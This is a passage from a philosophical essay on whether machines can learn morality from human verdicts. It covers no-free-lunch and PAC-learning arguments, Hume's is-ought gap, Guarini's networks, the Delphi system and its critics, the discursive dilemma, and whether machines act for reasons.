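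Human moral competence is evidence of a pattern only in the cases it covers. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a person with full practical wisdom, who judges reliably across the complete range of new circumstances, must have at least an implicit grasp of exceptionless principles. Some critics reply that actual moral skill is more modest and can fail in utterly novel circumstances. If they are right, familiar cases may have a learnable pattern that does not extend to the cases where human judgment fails, and we could not expect a machine trained on human verdicts to do better there.

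### What a hundred examples leave open

Even if a pattern exists, a learner has to find it from a limited number of cases. If people have labelled 100 of the 1,024 possible cases in the earlier example with ten yes-or-no features, each of the other 924 could be right or wrong, so 2⁹²⁴ complete labellings fit the data. Any given unseen case is labelled "right" in exactly half of them, so the data alone give no reason to prefer either verdict.

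A learner that predicts anything must therefore favour some labellings over others before it sees the data, a preference called its inductive bias. The care robot's builders supplied one by choosing a weighted sum, which cannot represent most labellings. Evolutionary search has another when its fitness score penalises extra hidden units.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, generalise the point. If every possible labelling gets equal weight, any two learning methods have the same expected accuracy on unseen cases, which is 50% when there are two verdicts. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues apply this result to moral learning in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*. A method that does especially well on one family of functions must do worse on the rest, so its builders can guarantee a small error only if they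 know that the true moral function belongs to a suitable family. In their illustration, the true verdict on each point depends on which of several centres is nearest. Two methods classify every training sample correctly, but the one that assumes a similar structure makes fewer mistakes on new points than the other, an ordinary multi-layer network.

The theorem does not show that machines cannot learn morality, because it gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all of them are patternless, like the coin-toss table. A file that lists the verdicts for all 1,024 cases takes 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible files shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 16 million has a description even 25 bits shorter than the full list. Averaged over all these labellings, the theorem applies to children as well as machines, and to recognising horses as well as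 cruelty. Nobody who thinks that children can learn right from wrong believes that moral verdicts are patternless.

Shaw and colleagues mention the proposal that neural networks succeed because they implicitly favour the kinds of function that occur in nature. They add that this preference is far too vague to support guarantees about moral actions.

Because a learner needs a bias, it cannot take its morality from the data alone. Howard and Muntean write no moral rules into their agent, but somebody still decides which features describe a case and how complex the network may be. These choices have moral consequences, as the unrecorded promise in the lifeboat example shows.

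### Predicting a case without first finding a rule

Particularists might hope for a learner that goes directly from old cases to new ones. Harman (2005), in *Moral particularism and transduction*, asks whether someone can be justified in a particular moral judgment that does not rest on an exceptionless general principle, even a tacit one. He treats this as an instance of a wider question about transduction, a form of inference that the statistician Vladimir Vapnik studied. In ordinary induction, a learner uses labelled examples to find a rule and applies it to any new case. In transduction, the learner is also given the new cases, unlabelled, and predicts labels only for those cases.

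Suppose the care robot considers only the risk of going without the medicine. Its records contain one patient at risk 2, labelled "leave", and one at risk 8, labelled "tell". An inductive learner might put the boundary halfway between them, at 5, and would then tell the doctor about a patient at 5.5. A transductive learner first looks at the patients who have refused medicine today. If their risks are 3, 4, 5, 5.5 and 7.5, the widest gap is between 5.5 and 7.5, so the learner puts the boundary there and leaves the patient at 5.5 alone. If tomorrow's patients are at 3, 5.5, 6.5 and 7, the widest gap is between 3 and 5.5, so the learner tells the doctor about the patient at 5.5.

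This method is sensible if cases fall into natural clusters. Harman reports that, according to statistical learning theory, transduction can be more effective than methods that generalise first, and concludes that it can be reasonable in morality as elsewhere. He says that whether people actually reason this way is a difficult empirical question.

The comparison helps particularists in one way, by showing that a prediction can be reasonable without a prior general rule. But in the example, the same patient gets different treatment depending on who else refused medicine that day. Unless the other patients affect what she is owed, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Particularists want a verdict to depend on the details of the case itself, not on the other cases in the queue.

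Most trained agents are not transductive anyway. Harman and Kulkarni observe that a feed-forward network with fixed weights defines a function from input features to a classification, and that this function specifies a rule. So the lifeboat agent, which Howard and Muntean present as an illustration of particularism, follows a rule once training stops. That rule may be far too long to state and may explain nothing, so it need not be a principle of the kind Dancy opposes, and such a network can still model judgment without principles.

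### Guarini's networks

Dancy suggested that neural networks might help explain how people could judge cases without principles. Marcello Guarini tested the idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). The experiment was tiny by present standards and is now mainly of historical interest, but the paper's argument about revising verdicts still matters.

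In each of Guarini's cases, one person killed another or allowed the other to die, with some motive or consequence. For example, Jack might kill Jill in self-defence, or Jill might let Jack die to make money. Guarini used a simple recurrent network, which processes a case one part at a time. After each part, the network copies the state of its hidden units into a set of context units and uses this copy when it processes the next part, so it still has a trace of "kills" when it gets to "in self-defence". After the last part, it classifies the act as acceptable or unacceptable.

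Guarini trained the network on labelled cases and then tested it on cases he had kept out of the training set. It classified most of these test cases as expected, although nobody had given it a principle about killing.

Guarini accepted that a system might classify a fair range of cases without consulting explicit principles. His doubts concerned *re*classification, which people do when they notice that their verdicts conflict. Suppose someone thinks it acceptable to let a patient die in order to end extreme suffering, but unacceptable to kill the patient for the same reason. A critic can ask whether the one feature that differs between the cases justifies the different verdicts. The person must then either change a verdict or rely on a contributory principle, that killing counts against an act in a way that letting die does not. Guarini concluded that moral principles best explain this process.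 These principles can be contributory, so his argument does not require any principle that settles a verdict outright. His network learned from the labels it received and did not check its own verdicts in this way.

A particularist can reply that the difference between killing and letting die might matter in this pair of cases without mattering in others. But then the comparison would give no guidance about a third case, which is often why people compare cases. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini presented further recurrent networks and argued that Dancy's particularism has trouble explaining why some cases are more similar than others, which matters for any argument by analogy.

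The networks are weaker evidence about whether morality as a whole has a learnable pattern. Guarini selected the few parts that made up each case, and some of them, such as the defence of an innocent person, already contained a moral judgment. McDowell's outsider would have to find the pattern without this selection or these judgments.

### What a guarantee about moral error would require

Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist, asked whether builders could use statistical learning to embed morality in a machine and still prove that nothing morally wrong would happen. Shaw and colleagues answer that no such absolute proof is possible, but that learning theory can limit the error under certain conditions. They use a result from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. Let *H* be a finite family of functions that contains the true one, and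 let |*H*| be their number. A learner that picks any function in *H* that fits all its examples will, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, be wrong on at most a share *ε* of new cases, provided that the number of examples *m* satisfies

*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)).

A function that is wrong on more than a share *ε* of cases agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − *ε*, and with all *m* examples with probability below (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−*εm*). The chance that some such function in the family agrees with all *m* examples is therefore at most |*H*|*e*^(−*εm*). Requiring this bound to be at most *δ* gives the formula.

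Suppose that an act is wrong exactly when some of the ten features are present and some others are absent. Each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives a sample size of 140 random cases. If the builders instead allow all 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings, the sample size rises to 7,128, about seven times the number of different cases that are possible.

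The saving depends on the true function being one of the 59,049. If morality contains a single exception that the family cannot express, the guarantee no longer applies. The dispute about shapelessness therefore matters in practice, because someone has to know the moral function's shape before using the data to prove anything about it.

The guarantee also assumes that the training cases and the new cases are independent random draws from the same source. Harman and Kulkarni defend this assumption for tasks such as reading handwritten postcodes, and add that slow change does little harm. But a care robot that moves from a surgical ward to a hospice faces a sudden change, so its record on the ward does not guarantee how well it will perform in the hospice.

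Learning a pattern from moral cases also requires labels for the correct verdicts. Harman and Kulkarni discuss whether learning theory could improve jury verdicts, which would require data on which past verdicts were correct, and wonder whether experienced judges could provide it. Moral cases raise the same problem, but they have no obvious counterpart to the judges. Shaw and colleagues hold that builders can prove an action moral only relative to a particular ethical theory, if at all, and Kant and Mill would label some cases differently.

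Even if all these conditions hold, *ε* is an average. If one refusal in 200 comes from a delirious patient, a robot that gets every such case wrong can still meet a 1% limit. Builders can give more weight to the worst errors, as Harman and Kulkarni suggest, but then someone has to decide how much worse they are. Reducing the overall error to one in a million would take about 14 million labelled cases, even for the family of 59,049 rules.

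Shaw and colleagues propose a less demanding test, arguing that machines should not be held to a higher standard than people. A group of agents would learn from human examples and from one another, and the builders would prove that the group settles on shared verdicts. The proof would show that the verdicts are stable, but the agents could still agree on a mistake. Shaw and colleagues concede that finding the right family of functions and enough training cases for the full guarantee may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand.

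## Can records of what people do show a machine what it ought to do?

A pattern in moral behaviour data can be real and learnable but still unjust. Suppose the nurses who labelled the care robot's cases took refusals less seriously from patients with a foreign accent. None of them intended this, and it can't be seen in any single label. If each case description includes a mark *f*, which is 1 for a patient with such an accent, training will give *f* a positive weight, say 1. The patient in the earlier example was three hours late, at risk 7, and had explained her refusal. She scored −0.2, so the robot left her alone. With a foreign accent, she would score 0.8, and the robot would tell the doctor.

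The robot has made no mistake by the standard of its training error, because it gives the verdict the nurses would have given. More data from the same ward would only make the estimate of the weight more precise. Deleting *f* would help only if nothing else in the description, such as the patient's name, carried the same information. The complaint is that the nurses ought to have judged differently, and a record of how they judged cannot establish that.

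### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume noticed a general form of this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs in propositions joined by "is" and "is not", then switch without explanation to propositions joined by "ought". He thought "ought" expresses a new relation, which the writers needed to explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* summarises his position as the view that nobody can simply deduce statements of moral obligation from statements of fact.

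On the ward, the faulty inference would run as follows.

1. The nurses tell the doctor more readily when a patient has a foreign accent.
2. Therefore the robot ought to tell the doctor more readily when a patient has a foreign accent.

The premise can be true while the conclusion is false. Adding the premise that the robot ought to do whatever the nurses do would make the argument valid, but that premise is itself a claim about what ought to be done, and the ward's records do not support it.

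Labels do not avoid the difficulty, even though "wrong" is already a moral word. The dataset records only that a nurse called an act "wrong", which is a fact about her and does not show that the act was wrong.

Her label can still be evidence without being proof, because if she is a good judge of such cases, the act probably was wrong. The robot's builders assume that she is a good judge when they hire her, and this is a moral assumption. It may well be true, and then a machine trained on her labels may behave well. Hume's gap therefore does not rule out practical reduction, though it does mean that nobody can establish the moral quality of the data from the data alone.

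### Rivelli's Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle

Luca Rivelli combines Hume's gap with two other difficulties in *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle*, a paper in the proceedings of the *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (edited by Gaudl, Ryan and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a machine could not discover an ethics entirely by itself from observed data, because people must choose an ethical framework, choose the biases that guide learning, and turn abstract norms into decisions. He thinks that each of these needs alone would rule this out.

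The need to choose a framework comes from Hume's gap. A machine can learn from behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain what people do. Rivelli points out that a car trained this way on aggressive city drivers will put speed before the safety of pedestrians. If the builders train the machine on moral philosophy and include only texts that agree with one another, they have chosen the ethics themselves, but if they include conflicting theories, the texts give the machine no basis for preferring one.

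A machine could follow whichever theory is most common in the texts, but popularity does not make a theory correct. The dilemma is less serious for everyday conduct, because people who disagree about theories agree about many cases. Kantians and utilitarians both condemn torturing a child for fun, and a machine can learn this without choosing between their theories.

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner needs some preference that does not come from the data, so someone has to choose its biases. Rivelli adds that in ethics this choice is never purely technical. He gives the example of a hospital program that estimates each patient's probability of being at high risk and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches a threshold such as 0.80. He observes that a high threshold saves resources but misses more patients.

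A short calculation shows how much a threshold can imply. Let a missed high-risk patient be *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and let *p* be the patient's probability of being at high risk. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pk*, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The alarm is the better choice when *pk* > 1 − *p*, that is, when

*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

A threshold of 0.80 is therefore right only if *k* = 0.25, which means one false alarm is as bad as four missed patients. A hospital that considers a missed patient nine times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 0.1. An engineer could easily set it at 0.80 without intending to treat false alarms as worse than missed patients.

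A threshold is not strictly an inductive bias, because it affects what the program does with an estimate, not how it learns. Rivelli's other example, logistic regression, fits the theorems better. This method adds up weighted symptoms and tends to miss unusual combinations that can matter in elderly patients. Both examples support his claim that technical choices have moral consequences, but they do not show that a human being has to make these choices. The theorems require a bias, which could come from anywhere except the data. Nobody chose children's biases, for example, which come partly from evolution.

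Rivelli calls the remaining difficulty the "ought-is gap", a name he takes from work on how medical ethics gets from theory to practice. Even a machine with the right norms would have to fit them to the circumstances, take account of what the people affected think is right, and revise its approach when the results are bad. Rivelli concludes that human beings must take part, because he holds that ethics is for them. But a good doctor also consults patients and learns from the results, and that doesn't mean someone else makes the doctor's moral decisions. Rivelli concedes that this is the weakest part of his case, and that machines that learn continuously from their surroundings might partly close the gap.

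Rivelli counts the principle as confirmed whenever people intervene at any of these points, even if they only pick the training texts. Almost every real system meets this weak condition, including Howard and Muntean's agent, so the conclusion is modest. It does not refute practical reduction, which does not require a machine to find its own data. Rivelli wants data-driven ethics to remain joint work between people and machines, with people having the final authority.

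Hume's gap is a greater problem for constitutive reduction, because the robot on the prejudiced ward has learned a pattern from moral behaviour data, and this does not make it moral. Appealing to Jackson's mature folk morality works well if the prejudice is limited to one ward. If most of society shares it, a defender of the reduction has to hope that removing the inconsistencies in people's views would also remove the prejudice.

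### Principles from philosophy, facts from data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, trace part of the confusion to the word "values", which can mean what people happen to prefer or principles that they can defend. They argue that a machine that learns people's preferences has not learned what is right, and that to think otherwise is to commit the naturalistic fallacy. (G. E. Moore introduced this term in 1903 for the related mistake of defining "good" in natural terms.) One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users. After some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down.

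Kim and colleagues doubt that unbiased people can be found for machines to learn from. They cite research on "bounded ethicality", in which people violate their own moral beliefs without noticing, for instance by favouring members of their own group. Studies have found professional ethicists as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people. A trained machine cannot supply the principles for judging its own training data either, because that would be circular.

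Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the principles come from moral philosophy and machine learning only establishes facts. They write an agent's plan as

*C*(*a*) ⇒ *A*(*a*),

which means that agent *a* regards the reasons *C* as justifying the action *A*. Their generalisation principle, which descends from Kant, permits a plan only if *a* can rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could act on them while *a*'s own reasons still held. For each plan, the principle yields a factual claim called a test proposition. If the claim is false, the plan is unethical.

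Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren on every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. The test is whether sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. If data show that most motorists would then ignore sirens, the plan fails. This fact about motorists comes from the data, but it is morally relevant because of the principle.

People's opinions can be relevant facts too. In some places drivers expect others to pull out into traffic without waiting for a gap, and they make room, but elsewhere the same manoeuvre causes accidents. A machine can learn the local custom from data, so a second principle, which requires the agent to maximise utility, has different implications in different places. A third principle forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. It allows someone to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car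 the pedestrian hasn't noticed, because the pedestrian planned to cross only if no car was coming.

The result of applying the generalisation principle depends heavily on how one states the agent's reasons. A thief might say that she steals because she wants a watch, can get away with it and has a surname of 19 letters. Everyone with those reasons could steal without shops noticing, because so few people have all three. Kim and colleagues rule this out by requiring the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act, which excludes the length of her surname. But a trained network has no list of reasons to inspect. Kim and colleagues therefore accept that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must consist of rules, which brings back the difficulties of top-down design.

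People also still have to choose the principles. Kim and colleagues explain why theirs are reasonable but do not try to defend them fully, and other philosophers would choose differently. The advantage of the hybrid is that it makes this choice explicit, whereas the choice can be hidden in a million labels. Kim and colleagues also grant that bottom-up learning does not automatically commit the fallacy, particularly if independent principles validate what the machine has learned. On that view, a machine trained on examples could behave well, but its builders would need something besides the examples to know that it did.

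### Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn morality from many human verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Users typed in an act or a moral statement, and the program returned a short verdict such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries from the public. Language models have advanced enormously since then, so Delphi's results are out of date, but the arguments about it apply to any machine trained on people's verdicts.

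The builders started with a version of T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable values, that had been further trained on common-sense questions. They used this version because moral verdicts often depend on knowing how the world works. For example, someone has to know what electricity does to see why a child should not touch a socket with a coin. The builders then trained the model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The workers were mostly white, educated and American. The collection contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments, because software produced many of the examples by rewording or negating existing ones.

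*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, reports that Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank. The language model GPT-3 matched 60.2%, or 82.8% when given sample answers, and the later GPT-4 matched 79.5% without samples. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the examples, which suggests that much of the pattern in everyday verdicts is easy to learn. Its verdicts also changed with context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

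Delphi's 92.8% score measures agreement with crowdworkers, so reproducing a prejudice they share would raise it. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's site easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and gave a negative answer only at $15 billion. Some answers were merely inconsistent. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* notes that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable.

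Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice more systematically. They combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. It did worst on economic status, with an error rate of about 6%, and made no errors on gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%.

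The difference between the two wordings is a small example of Hume's gap. A statement that poor people have a certain right can be read as a report on how the world treats them, and Delphi's data apparently contained both such reports and statements of the ideal. The test also needed a standard from outside the data, because the researchers could count these answers as errors only by assuming that everyone has the rights in the Declaration, whatever the crowdworkers thought.

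### The tyranny of the mean

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, consider any model of this kind unsafe, however accurate it becomes. They object partly to the data, much of which came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Many of the verdicts were also not moral ones. For example, Delphi rated drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy as bad, which is sound health advice. In an earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), they also argue that merging several datasets does not make the moral views in them diverse.

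Better data could answer these complaints, but not the charge that Delphi is normative. Its builders described it as a model of *descriptive* ethics, which studies what people believe about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues reply that issuing a moral verdict on a new case is prescriptive, whatever the builders intend. This claim is too general, because a program could predict that 80% of a certain group would condemn an act without prescribing anything. But Delphi's output was "it's wrong", with no mention of whose opinion this was. Researchers also used its predictions as norms, to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful acts and to select morally better sentences for stories.

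Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close. They argue that morality, unlike the weight of an ox, has no single answer that anyone can verify. They point to hostility towards Roma people, which is the majority view in parts of Europe.

Their conclusion does not depend on the disputed premise that moral questions lack a single answer. Crowds are good at guessing an ox's weight because individual errors tend to cancel out. If 101 judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A shared prejudice can push the chance below 50%, and then a larger crowd does worse.

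The deeper problem for Talat and colleagues is that moral views improve through disagreement. The abolition of slavery depended on people who disputed what most others accepted. A model that turns existing opinion into verdicts relies on majority opinion but gives nobody a chance to argue back, which they call "populism without democracy". They would prefer safety measures that work like seat belts, which protect people without making moral judgments. Their objection is a good reason not to treat such a model as an authority, but it is a weaker objection to a care robot if ward staff can overrule its verdicts and revise its labels.

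### The builders' defence

In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi's design by appeal to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed a procedure for ethics that collects people's judgments on particular cases and looks for principles behind them. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of this, and argue that learning from many people's views leaves less room for the researchers' own. But Rawls restricted the procedure to competent judges, who among other things had to know their own biases and try to allow for them, and Delphi's crowdworkers did not have to pass any such test.

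Jiang and colleagues agree that crowdsourced judgments are not enough. They follow Rawls's later method of reflective equilibrium, which adjusts principles and judgments to fit each other. They tried two ways of adding principles to the crowdsourced judgments.

For Delphi+, the researchers selected 78,131 queries from the public website, most of them about gender, race or other social identities, and had crowdworkers correct the answers. After the model was also trained on this material, its error rate on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the statements were worded with "should". Crowdworkers still supplied the verdicts, but the researchers decided, for the sake of justice, which questions mattered.

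A hybrid version of Delphi adds ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It splits a described act into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from the rules. It then links verdicts that contradict each other and searches for the set that best satisfies the logical constraints. Its verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" is negative. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. The lower score does not necessarily mean that its verdicts were morally worse, because the Norm Bank only records crowdworkers' judgments.

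Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is not ready to guide daily decisions. Their improvements to it give some support to practical reduction, because more examples made Delphi+ less prejudiced without any written rule. The improvements also weaken the hope of keeping the researchers' values out of the machine.

### Three judges and no coherent verdict

Combining the answers of several judges can make a dataset incoherent, even if none of them is prejudiced. Suppose three nurses agree that the robot should tell the doctor about a refusal if and only if the patient is in serious danger *and* did not understand what she was refusing, but they disagree about one patient.

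| | Is she in serious danger? | Did she fail to understand? | Should the robot tell the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each nurse is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that everyone agrees follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that treats all judges alike and all propositions alike can always combine consistent individual judgments on such linked questions into a complete and consistent collective judgment.

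A program that learned the majority answer to each question separately would answer yes, yes and no. A robot trained only on the last column would leave the patient alone, while one that learned the first two columns and applied the nurses' shared standard would tell the doctor. The builders therefore determine what happens to the patient when they choose which question to ask the nurses. A consistency check like the one in the Delphi hybrid would detect the contradiction, but it would still have to discard a premise or the conclusion, and the weights its designers set would determine which.

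The dilemma can arise only when at least one premise has 75% support or less. If shares *x* and *y* of the judges accept the two premises, at least *x* + *y* − 1 of them accept both. When each premise has more than 75% support, more than half of the judges accept both, and so a majority also accepts the conclusion. In the example, each premise has two-thirds support, which guarantees only one-third support for the conclusion. Combined verdicts are therefore safest on questions that hardly anyone disputes, and those are the questions on which people least need a machine's advice.

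In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally that combining people's opinions only moves the moral choices to whoever decides who has a say, how to record the answers and which procedure to apply. Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies every condition on a short list that all look reasonable, so the designers must give up at least one. Amartya Sen added that some matters should be left to the individual, as a patient might reasonably say about her own medicine, however the nurses vote.

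The same difficulty affects a single judge weighing several considerations. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a program deciding whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. In their scoring, removal does well on protecting children and badly on preserving history. Leaving the post up does badly on protecting children but well on public access and on history. If an option needs two points in its favour, the program may leave the post up but may not remove it. If any point against an option rules it out, the program may do neither. The scores are the same in both cases, so the different results come from the rule for combining them.

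### Learning from imperfect teachers

Defenders of trained agents can point out that children also learn morality from imperfect people. Children see adults lie and belittle strangers, yet some grow up to reject their parents' prejudices. If Hume's gap stopped learners from acquiring good judgment from flawed examples, no human would have acquired it. The gap limits what examples can prove, but a learner may still come to judge well.

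But even on this reply, examples are only part of a moral education. Parents also give reasons, and children ask for them. A child who has been treated unfairly has learned something that a list of verdicts does not contain. People often outgrow a prejudice by thinking about it, and critics doubt that a model fitted to data can do anything comparable.

Moral behaviour data can also contain criticism and reform. Both abolitionists and slaveholders wrote about slavery, and a language model can learn from both. Delphi's lower error rate with "should" is modest evidence that a model can pick up an ideal that its society fails to meet. But if only one text in twenty in an archive condemned slavery, a model that returned the most common verdict would call slavery acceptable. To reach the reformers' verdict, it would need to give better arguments more weight, or its builders would have to do so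 when they prepared the data. A model might instead learn the direction of past reforms, such as the extension of rights to excluded groups, and project it forward. That would sometimes give the right answer, but a trend is only another fact about what people have done, and societies have also taken rights away.

The best defence of practical reduction is that people can select data on moral grounds. Once the hospital notices the bias about accents, it can create identically labelled pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's accent, and retrain the robot. With enough such pairs, the weight on *f* should shrink towards zero. The robot then treats patients more fairly because of the patterns it has learned, without anyone having written a rule about accents.

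In this defence, the moral insight comes from whoever noticed the bias, not from the original records. This doesn't prevent anyone from building a well-behaved machine, but it raises the question of who is responsible for the choice of data. It also limits what selecting data can achieve. Kim and colleagues' evidence about ethicists suggests that even careful selectors will overlook some of their own prejudices, so those prejudices will stay in the data and the retrained robot will keep learning them.

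## Does reaching the right verdict amount to moral reasoning?

Suppose the care robot's builders have removed every prejudice from the nurses' labels, and the robot now gives the right verdict on every refusal. A critic can still deny that it reasons morally, because it is possible to reach a right verdict without moral reasoning.

The classic example is the shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant held that the shopkeeper's conduct accords with duty but has no moral worth. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, gives the modern parallel of a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, and not because of the moral reason against telling it.

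Moral performance is giving acceptable moral answers, and moral competence is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. This distinction doesn't depend on Kant's view that kindness from sympathy lacks moral worth, which many philosophers find too strict. The shopkeeper performs perfectly as long as honesty is profitable. But he would have no reason to charge a fair price to a stranger who was leaving town for good, and we couldn't tell this from his past sales.

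### Can a machine act for a reason?

The shopkeeper has a reason for what he does, even if it is the wrong one. It is less clear that the care robot has any. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why someone acts from the reasons *for which* she acts. Oversleeping may explain why a student missed a lecture, but it was not her reason for missing it. If she sees a doctor because she constantly oversleeps, she is acting on that consideration. When the care robot phones the doctor about a patient at risk 8, the risk is a reason why it phones, since a lower risk would have put the score below zero. It does not follow that the robot takes the risk to count in favour of phoning.

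Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for moral reasons. They were writing about autonomous weapons and wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their first argument in three steps.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
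2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

The second premise relies on the work of philosophers such as McDowell and Dancy. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that the first premise overlooks machine learning, which needs no such list. This is a good reply to the argument, but an agent trained on behaviour might still lack moral judgment for some other reason.

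Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument, which does not involve rules, is that a machine never acts for the right reasons because it does not act for reasons at all. On one account, acting for a reason means acting from a belief and a desire. On another, it means taking some consideration to count in favour of the act. They hold that a machine does neither. To show why this matters, they imagine a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group, and who kills only legitimate targets. They also imagine a sociopath who fights within the rules but is unmoved by moral considerations. People are uneasy about sending either man to war, and an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

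The racist soldier is a weaker comparison, because he is disturbing for his hatred, which a weapon does not have. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill? (2022)* uses this difference to argue that, since real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, it may be morally better to deploy something that cannot act for the wrong ones. A machine might also make fewer mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier of sound judgment who picks an inappropriate target 20% of the time with a machine that does so 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that gains of this kind could outweigh their objection, so their argument does little to undermine practical reduction. It does threaten constitutive reduction if they are right that no machine can take anything as a reason.

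Patrick Butlin, whose view Semler discusses, has a less demanding account, on which some learning programs act for reasons in a minimal sense without having beliefs or desires. Such a program has a goal, predicts where each available move would lead, and picks the one with the highest predicted long-term reward. Given the program's goal, the fact that a move leads to a large reward counts in favour of making it, and the program uses that fact.

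Semler answers that these reasons would still not be moral ones. A chatbot trained on people's ratings avoids sexist text because raters scored it low, and it would have produced such text if they had scored it high. Approval plays the same role for the chatbot as profit does for the shopkeeper. The same seems true of the care robot, which was trained to match whatever the nurses said.

This answer is too quick, because a trained system may respond to something other than what its training rewarded. A child whose parents reward her for telling the truth may at first do so only to please them, but she can come to care about honesty and tell the truth even when it displeases them. Semler thinks children can do this because they learn to reflect critically on moral principles, and doubts that training on patterns and ratings gives a machine this ability. Semler may be right, but how a machine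 was rewarded does not settle whether it has learned to reflect in this way.

### Two classifiers that agree

A small example shows how much reaching the right verdict can differ from moral reasoning. Suppose a classifier reads short descriptions of acts. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the act harms someone against their will, and *x*₂ be 1 if the description contains a word people associate with harm, such as "hit", "poison" or "knife".

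| Description | Harm, *x*₁ | Harm word, *x*₂ | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training cases* | | | |
| He hit the boy for crying | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| She put poison in her neighbour's tea | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| He made the boy a sandwich | 0 | 0 | Acceptable |
| She poured her neighbour some tea | 0 | 0 | Acceptable |
| *New cases* | | | |
| The surgeon took a knife and removed the tumour | 0 | 1 | Acceptable |
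| He told the blind man the road was clear, knowing that a lorry was coming | 1 | 0 | Wrong |

One classifier tracks harm and returns "wrong" when *x*₁ is above 0.5. The other tracks words and returns "wrong" when *x*₂ is above 0.5. Both classify all four training cases correctly. On the new cases, the word classifier labels the surgeon's act wrong, but not that of the man who sends a blind pedestrian in front of a lorry.

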